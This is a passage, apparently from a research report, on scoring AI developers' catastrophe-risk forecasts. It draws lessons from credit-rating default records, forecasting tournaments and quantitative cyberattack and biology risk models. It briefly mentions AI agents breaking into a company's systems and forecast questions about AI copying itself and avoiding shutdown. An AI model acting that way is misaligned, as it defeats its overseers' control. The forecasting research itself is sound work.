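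The SEC proposed a standard definition of default in 2011 because agencies' own definitions differed. Under the form's instructions, defaults include any failure to pay on time and anything else the agency's own definition covers. An agency can therefore use a broader definition but can't exclude missed payments.

Withdrawn ratings are harder to deal with. Most ratings are withdrawn because the borrower has repaid its debt or been bought by another company. The agency KBRA found that 91.6% of the ratings it withdrew between 2011 and 2025 had ended in full repayment. But S&P says it also withdraws ratings when some companies in financial difficulty stop supplying the information it needs. Each year 15% of companies rated CCC or below have their ratings withdrawn, compared with 3% of those rated AAA. If S&P dropped companies with withdrawn ratings from its record, its weakest grades would look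 safer than they are.

Ten years after starting at B, 55% of companies no longer have a rating. S&P tries to keep following companies after it withdraws their ratings, and 14.8% of the defaults in its database came after withdrawal. These defaults count in the multi-year rates of every cohort the company belonged to, but not in the annual rate for the year of default if S&P withdrew the rating before 1 January of that year. If S&P loses track of a company, its default may never appear in the database.

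A scheme for AI developers would need a similar rule. Without one, a developer that expected a bad result could stop forecasting or retire the model, and its record would contain only the forecasts that went well.

### Triple-A mortgage securities before 2008

No AAA-rated company in S&P's study defaulted in 2008 or 2009, but AAA ratings on securities backed by American home loans proved badly wrong over the same period.

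A bank makes such a security by pooling thousands of mortgages and selling slices of the repayments, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out all the others, so the agencies rated the top tranche AAA even when the loans were poor. Banks then pooled the middle tranches, typically rated BBB, and sliced them again to make collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, most of which the agencies also rated AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up, reported that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, only six private-sector American companies held that grade in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

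A downgrade isn't a loss, though, and losses varied enormously between the two products. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in the working paper *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and that the subprime ones, made from loans to riskier borrowers, did better than that. Compared with the headlines this is mild. Compared with what the grade meant it is terrible, because Moody's own table of expected losses allowed its top grade 0.0055% over ten years, about 400 times less. (The comparison is rough, since the securities were of different ages and other agencies had graded some of them.)

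CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2011), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimated write-downs of $420 billion on CDOs made from such securities, or 65% of the amount issued. According to S&P figures cited in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P had put the chance that a AAA CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% of them did.

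The agencies' good record on companies did not carry over to top tranches, mainly because a corporate default table tests the chance that one borrower fails, whereas the risk of a top tranche depends on the chance that many fail together.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. But suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall nationwide, and that each loan has a 30% chance of default if they do and a 2.2% chance if they don't. Each loan's overall chance of default is still about 5%, but the top tranche now has about a 10% chance of a loss, because more than 20 loans will almost certainly default if prices fall. An analyst who estimated every loan's default risk correctly but assumed independence would underestimate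 the tranche's risk by a factor of millions.

Counting past defaults would not have exposed the mistake while house prices were rising, because the two versions of the pool look similar in a good year. The model's inputs were also out of date, because lenders had loosened their standards and the loans going into the pools in 2006 were worse than those the agencies had data on. Bankers who knew the rating models could also adjust a pool until it only just earned the grade they wanted, whereas an ordinary company can hardly adjust its whole business that way.

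The agencies' corporate record was real evidence and remained accurate, but it showed almost nothing about whether they understood house prices. Similarly, an AI developer's excellent record of forecasting minor misuse would show almost nothing about its ability to forecast a catastrophe that depended on something minor misuse never involves, such as several safeguards failing for one shared reason.

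### Whether publication restrained the agencies

Agencies published default studies for years before the 2008 financial crisis, and in theory their reputations would keep them honest. An obvious weakness of this theory is that since the 1970s the big agencies have earned most of their rating fees from the companies and banks whose debt they rate. S&P began charging bond issuers in 1974, some years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* They found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while only Moody's charged issuers, and that S&P's ratings rose to match after it began charging them too.

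Competition seems to have made credit ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings rose and became worse predictors of default. These were the ratings with the longest published record.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its own model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded most severely. Investors could see the ratings and the agency's track record, but not the adjustments.

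In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), *Rating the raters*, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. If those products bring in most of its income, it is profitable for the agency to build a good reputation and then inflate its ratings. Moody's and S&P were becoming more dependent on such products before 2007. An AI developer forecasting the risk of its own AI models is in a worse position than either, because it is both the agency and the issuer, and its income depends on releasing the models.

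The Dodd-Frank reforms haven't clearly succeeded either. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that the Act made corporate ratings more accurate. After it passed, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The study can't show the effect of standardised statistics, because its data end in 2012, two years before the SEC adopted the standard matrix. The same package of SEC rules barred sales staff from taking part in ratings and required agencies to review the work of analysts who had left for companies they had rated, which suggests the SEC didn't expect publishing statistics to be enough on its own.

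Published default statistics do let outsiders see which products are defaulting. KBRA reported in July 2026 that defaults among the structured products it had rated since 2011 were mainly in commercial mortgage securities, and mostly in tranches it had initially graded BBB or lower. If ratings work, defaults should be concentrated in the lower grades. But those years included no nationwide fall in American house prices like the one that began in 2006, so KBRA's ratings have not faced the conditions in which the older ratings failed.

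### Company-years and developer-years

S&P's record from 1981 to 2024 covers about 196,500 company-years, counting the companies on its list each January, and includes about 2,950 defaults. If all twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed had made forecasts for three years, they would have 36 developer-years, and S&P's record would be more than 5,000 times as large.

If serious incidents were as common among developers as defaults are among rated companies (1.5% a year), the chance of seeing none in those 36 developer-years would be 58%. At 3% a year it would still be one in three, so a clean record this short would do little to distinguish a safe industry from one twice as dangerous. To collect as many events as S&P has, the developers would need to forecast something that happened to each of them about 80 times a year. Attempts to misuse a chatbot are that common,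 but they are only distantly related to catastrophe.

The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because events cluster. S&P's overall default rate rose from 0.37% in 2007 to 4.15% in 2009, as the same recession hit thousands of companies. Twelve AI developers would not supply twelve independent pieces of evidence in a year either, because they train similar models, run them on similar infrastructure and face the same attackers. S&P has default data from several recessions since 1981, so it can check how each grade performs in one. AI developers have been through nothing comparable, and the models they would be forecasting about are newer than the mortgage securities were in 2006.

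## Forecasting tournaments: does short-run accuracy say anything about catastrophe?

No AI developer has a forecasting record comparable to S&P's on defaults, but a person can build a record in a few years by answering many questions that resolve soon. Forecasting researchers have asked whether people who do well on such questions deserve more trust when they forecast a catastrophe decades away.

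The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about human extinction by 2100, and participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they instead promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded people for predicting their peers' forecasts.

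The two groups ended far apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to figures quoted by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The early answers offered a possible way to decide which group to believe.

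### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three are scores on standard language model tests.

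| Result that occurred | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. The size of the experts' advantage on progress also depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts' forecasts fit them about 65 times better than the superforecasters' did (the product of the four ratios). If all four came from a single cause, faster progress in language models than anyone expected, the better figure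 is the ratio of the averages, about 2.5. The second reading seems closer to the truth.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst group was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't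 happen or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

This fits older evidence. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes an earlier study of political experts, whose forecasts resolved in one, three or five years. The experts struggled to do better than specialists from other fields, or to beat base rates on matters such as changes of leader.

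The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

With 38 questions, the tournament could only have detected a strong relationship. If 38 independent events each had a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who gave each one a 20% chance would still have about a one in six chance of getting a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave each one 10%. This would happen whenever six or more of the events occurred. The tournament's questions would separate forecasters less well, because several of their outcomes were correlated.

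Luck in the accuracy scores also makes real correlations look weaker. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If four fifths of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.13, which more often than not would be indistinguishable from chance. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.27, and the institute would almost certainly have detected it. So the result is evidence against a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk, but little evidence for or against a modest one.

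A correlation between short-run accuracy and catastrophic risk estimates also can't show whose estimates are right, only whether more accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower ones. If the poor forecasters were scattered evenly on both sides of the true risk and the good ones were close to it, the correlation would be zero even though short-run accuracy had carried over perfectly to catastrophic risk.

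### Why accuracy on precursors need not carry over

Short-run scores do little to distinguish between forecasters who disagree mainly about the long run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

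As the formula for P(C) showed, two forecasters who agree on P(Z) and disagree on P(C|Z) will get identical scores on Z for ever. A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, has a nearly pure example. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. This kind of exercise is called an adversarial collaboration. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. (They had started at 0.10% and 25%.)

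Yet the two groups gave almost the same forecast of the most obvious precursor. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

If we treat each group as one forecaster and suppose the catastrophe cannot happen without such AI, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe given such AI, P(C|Z), is 0.12/90, or about 0.13%. The worried group's is 20/88, or about 23%. If such AI arrives, the sceptics will get a Brier score of 0.010 for predicting it and the worried group 0.014. The sceptics' score will be slightly better, but the disagreement that matters, a factor of about 170 in P(C|Z), will be unchanged.

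Calibration doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe, because it is measured on events that have resolved, and none of those is a catastrophe. Both groups could be perfectly calibrated on every precursor question while one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

Only empirical evidence could give reason to expect short-run forecasting skill to carry over to catastrophic risks. The habits that make people accurate about next year, such as checking base rates and changing their minds when the evidence changes, may also make them more accurate about the distant future. A tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking people's accuracy identifies forecasters who substantially outperform the rest. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which recommends frequent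 tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, calls extending such methods to long horizons an open problem.

Forecasters can, however, shrink the untested part of a forecast by splitting it into steps. Suppose a developer says there is a 20% chance that its model will be able to run a whole cyberattack, a 10% chance of an attack costing over $1 billion if it can, and a 5% chance that such an attack leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. The 10% can be scored once the model is able to run a whole cyberattack, which leaves only the 5% beyond testing.

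### Value of information

If some precursors bear more on catastrophe than others, a scoring scheme should include questions about the ones that bear on it most. A question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of something else, here P(C).

Take a forecaster who believes that P(C) is 1%, P(Z) is 5% and P(C|Z) is 4%. Its estimates for the two possible answers have to average to 1%, so

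P(C|not Z) = (0.01 − 0.05 × 0.04) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0084, or 0.84%.

If Z happens, the forecaster's estimate rises by 3 percentage points. If Z doesn't happen, it falls by about 0.16 points. Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected change of

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

The rise and the fall each contribute 0.15 points. The two contributions are always equal, because a forecaster that expected its forecast to rise on average should already have raised it.

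We can also value the question by how much its answer is expected to improve the forecaster's score on C. Learning about Z lowers the forecaster's expected Brier score on the catastrophe from 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 to about 0.00985. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it to 0, so the answer about Z provides about 0.5% of the improvement that certainty would. Under the logarithmic score, it provides about 2.5%. Such percentages are comparable only if they use the same scoring rule.

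The choice of measure can reverse the order of two questions. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 1% to 50%. The expected change in the estimate is about 0.1 percentage points, a third of Z's, but the event improves the expected Brier score five times as much as Z does. It would also happen too rarely to be useful for grading a developer.

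### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used value of information to choose precursors. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would help reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

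The researchers compared 13 interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later ones, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

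The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, was worth 6.3% of the maximum. The next best was worth 3.6%, and the best platform question was worth 0.28%. So even the event these forecasters thought most informative would leave them nearly as unsure about extinction as before.

Some of the questions have precise rules that most companies' capability thresholds lack. The second-best question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several listed things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But this precision took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions.

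The study's main weakness is that value of information measures how far people expect to change their minds. If the eight raters share a wrong estimate of P(C|Z), the method will choose the wrong precursors, and the results won't show the error. The researchers propose to check, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. That would test whether the forecasters are consistent, but not whether they were right to update.

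Superforecasters tended to value precursor questions about concrete harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether AI had been successfully aligned (made to act as its developers intend). Someone designing a scoring scheme for developers would have to decide whose opinion to use.

It is also unclear whether some precursors should raise or lower forecasts of catastrophe. The experts thought that extinction was more than twice as likely if the event about frozen assets and blocked votes happened. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study asked why, since a frightening event might also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. They added that in the adversarial collaboration, the worried group would have lowered their estimate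 of catastrophe if a series of AI incidents killed many people or did great damage.

If P(C|Z) can be lower than P(C|not Z), a rising count of incidents might even be evidence that catastrophe is less likely. A developer could make that argument honestly or to excuse a year with many incidents.

### Questions that could narrow the disagreement

The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without any. For the median pair of participants, the answer should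 on average close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

Part of the reason is that people who had discussed the issue for eight weeks would probably have disagreed less to begin with if one likely event could settle most of the argument. Combining several questions might do better, but the researchers did not know how strongly the answers were correlated, so they could not say how much the combination would change anyone's view.

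Most of these questions resolve in 2030, and the METR question cannot resolve as no before then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the sort of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but breaking into another company's systems is a different ability from self-copying or avoiding shutdown. The institute leaves open how much to trust either group's forecasts about 2100 if that group turns out to be right about 2030.

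Forecasts of real harm may resolve sooner. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 16% to 18%.

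The same experts put the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, at 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Because any such catastrophe would also count as a harm event, their implied P(C|Z) is P(C)/P(Z), or between about 2% and 8%. This range is rough because the institute doesn't split the 62% by speed of progress. The harm event is a useful precursor because it has a numerical threshold and people expect it fairly soon, but it would resolve once for the whole industry, so it could give each developer only one score.

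The survey also shows how resolution rules can exclude relevant events. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models had already been released, so forecasters who expected governments to intervene got no credit for being right in substance.

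### The case against catastrophe probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI. Another is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, whose physics they understand, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which in the XPT produced estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as "the gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe.

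Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record does not make personal judgement about catastrophe reliable. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is not evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. They add that scores hardly penalize people for overestimating tiny risks. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of outscoring G.

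These numbers are for the case where F and G answer different questions, which a scoring scheme can avoid. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which would make up about 1,000 of those questions. A forecaster who said 1% about a series of one-in-a-million events would look wrong even sooner, since if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that 300 such events in a row all failed to happen. Two developers forecasting their own incidents are answering different questions, so the larger numbers apply to comparing them. It would be better to compare each developer with an outside forecaster who answers the same questions.

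This weakens the argument from scoring but not the one about aliens. Asking forecasters about hundreds of rare events that resolve can reveal who exaggerates small risks, but those events would still be unlike extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring pushes estimates up. Because the logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for a mistaken 0%, an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of its range. Its best report is actually the average of its range, but that can have much the same effect. A forecaster that thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one.

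Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, and agree that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably predict future ones well, but they object to how some milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that number, but only because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs.

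Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had answered part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay before it was written. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they concede that questions that resolve quickly are often of doubtful relevance, and that relevant questions can take decades to resolve. They say short-run questions help only if the events "are actual precursors". They propose asking both short-run and long-run questions, and argue that even forecasts limited to the next one to five years would be worth having, because governments could act on them in time. A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

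Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest reciprocal scoring for questions that will not resolve for decades. They put skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days. The researchers argue that if the teams cannot collude, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer, since the other team will be trying to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has matched ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they doubt that it works for extinction, where extra effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth and everyone can look up the last tournament's medians. AI developers scored this way could do well by repeating the industry's most recently published figure.

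## Scoring the parts of a risk model: cyberattacks and biology

If a forecaster splits a catastrophe into steps, other people can score at least some of the steps. SaferAI, whose researchers also led the review of twelve company frameworks, made one of the first detailed attempts to split up AI risks this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for building such risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The resulting models estimate expected damage in dollars a year, but the same structure could produce the probability of a catastrophe.

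### The six steps

1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The researchers' lists allowed 560 combinations. They kept nine that were realistic, and favoured those that had been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to make easier.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. The researchers then split the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, working backwards from the harm as a fault tree does.
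3. **Estimate each factor without AI.** This baseline comes from crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. **Choose test results that indicate how much AI could help.** The researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each factor.** The question takes the form: if an AI system could do this task and every easier one, but usually failed at harder ones, what would the factor be?
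6. **Combine the factors by simulation.**

### One scenario in numbers

In the scenario they document most fully, a criminal group of about ten people steals a medium-sized company's data, locks the company out of its own copy and demands a ransom. To estimate how many such groups there are, the researchers started with about 700 criminals and gangs that use other people's ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies this big, then applied two more rough percentages to get about ten groups. Their range is 1 to 40.

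The researchers estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways. In the first, an average attempt takes one person about five working days, so the six members who carry out attacks could make six attempts a week. The researchers thought that was too many for a group of ten to organise and halved it, which gives about 150 a year. Second, they divided the number of successful attacks in past records by an assumed success rate, which gives 350. Third, they calculated how many attempts a group would have to make to be paid about once a month, which gives 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

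The chance that an attempt succeeds is 6.4%. This is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that could fail, and they average about 74%. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly to restore its systems. The total is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To estimate what AI would add, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates for this scenario, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. This took too much of the experts' time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so for those the researchers used a language model to simulate five fictional experts.

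In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. In the simulated experts' estimates, the number of groups rises from 10 to about 12 with the best AI of late 2025, and to about 18 with AI that can do every task in the benchmark.

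The best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers warn against treating any of these results as a forecast. Even the human estimates have obvious flaws. For example, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

### How the uncertainty is carried through

For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a probability that the truth lies between those two limits. The researchers fit a curve to these answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves the connections between that person's views. This produces a range of possible totals.

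The average of the spread can differ a lot from the product of the best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted curve is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

If we treat 1 and 40 as the limits for the number of groups, the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5, although the best guess is 10. If an expert then thinks AI would raise the best guess to 11, with a range of 5 to 16, the average falls to 10.8, and AI appears to reduce the number of attackers. Similarly, in two of the study's scenarios the best AI of late 2025 seemed to lower the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts who gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

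The spread also leaves out chance variation from year to year, because it shows only how unsure the experts are about the average year. Someone scoring these estimates against a single year's crime figures would have to add that variation first, or the experts would look overconfident.

Rare, enormous losses are a bigger omission. The researchers think that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. They also think experts cannot easily allow for this by intuition. They expect their method to underestimate risk in such cases and recommend separately modelling the extremes, which are the cases that matter for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

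### Which parts could resolve within a year

| Quantity | Could it resolve within a year? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Yes, from published scores | They measure ability, not harm |
| Attempts to misuse one developer's models | Yes, from the developer's logs | The count depends on how hard the developer looks |
| Attempts by criminals everywhere | Hardly | Attackers and victims seldom report failures |
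| Success at a single step | Yes, in a controlled trial | Volunteers and test targets differ from real ones |
| Time saved by using AI | Yes, in a controlled trial | The result ages as models improve |
| Average damage per successful attack | Yes, from surveys | Surveys disagree |
| Damage from the worst attacks | No | There are too few of them |
| Chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe | No | It has never happened |

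The time AI saves per attempt is useful to measure because it affects how many attempts a group can make. If AI cut the effort per attempt from five days to two and a half, the capacity estimate for a ransomware group would double from 150 attempts a year to 300. A trial lasting a few weeks could measure the saving.

A forecast of damage can be scored only if the forecaster and the scorer agree on a source beforehand. The researchers found that one company's figure for the average ransom payment was about four times another's.

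In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues say they hope to register predictions before controlled studies of uplift. They also suggest checking their models against security companies' records. One model predicts that each ransomware group will make many more attempts once AI can do every BountyBench task, and they think security companies would notice the increase. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, that would be good evidence against the model.

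Such evidence would be hard to interpret, though. AI systems and criminal habits change at the same time, so a rise in attacks may not be caused by AI. The cyber models also leave out improvements in defence, so a forecaster who judged AI's abilities correctly could still make a wrong forecast because companies protected themselves better.

So far the researchers have mostly checked whether different methods agree. In one small experiment they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read the numbers carefully and could spot a bad one, but he might still share the field's mistakes.

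### Biology: a milestone and a trial

Biology has gone further, because people have forecast an intermediate quantity and seen it resolve, and a laboratory trial has tested another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, but only to about 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards.

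Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who gave the milestone a 5% chance of happening that year would get a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1.

This was a useful precursor question because it had a clear rule and resolved quickly. However, it tested only when the milestone would arrive. The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% remains untested, and if no such epidemic happens, it would take about 190 years for the record to favour the lower figure over the higher by ten to one.

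The laboratory trial, published in February 2026, provides evidence on whether the milestone mattered. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet without them, and had them attempt laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The individual tasks were more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the largest gap was on a task where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. A combined estimate put success on a typical task at 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.7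 to 2.6.

A single trial like this also does little to rank forecasters. If one had predicted a 5% success rate with AI and another 10%, four successes among 77 people would be only about three times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. The result is strong evidence against forecasts of dramatic help, because at a true rate of 15% there would be less than a 1% chance of four or fewer successes.

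Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from such a result also requires an estimate of what a given amount of help would do in the world. Murray and colleagues cite Luca Righetti (2025), who tries to estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Ten points is outside the trial's rough interval, which is some reassurance about the models it used, although its participants and tasks differed from those in Righetti's question.

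Those models date from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by early October 2026, so the best evidence on this factor is more than a year behind the systems developers now sell. A developer could forecast the result of the next trial before it starts, and the forecast would resolve in months.

### Errors that cancel, and errors that compound

A model can reach the right total with the wrong factors. In the ransomware scenario, each group makes 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% success rate, which gives about 13 successes. If each group actually made 400 attempts with a 3.2% success rate, the number of successes would be the same, and a check of total damage alone would miss the mistake.

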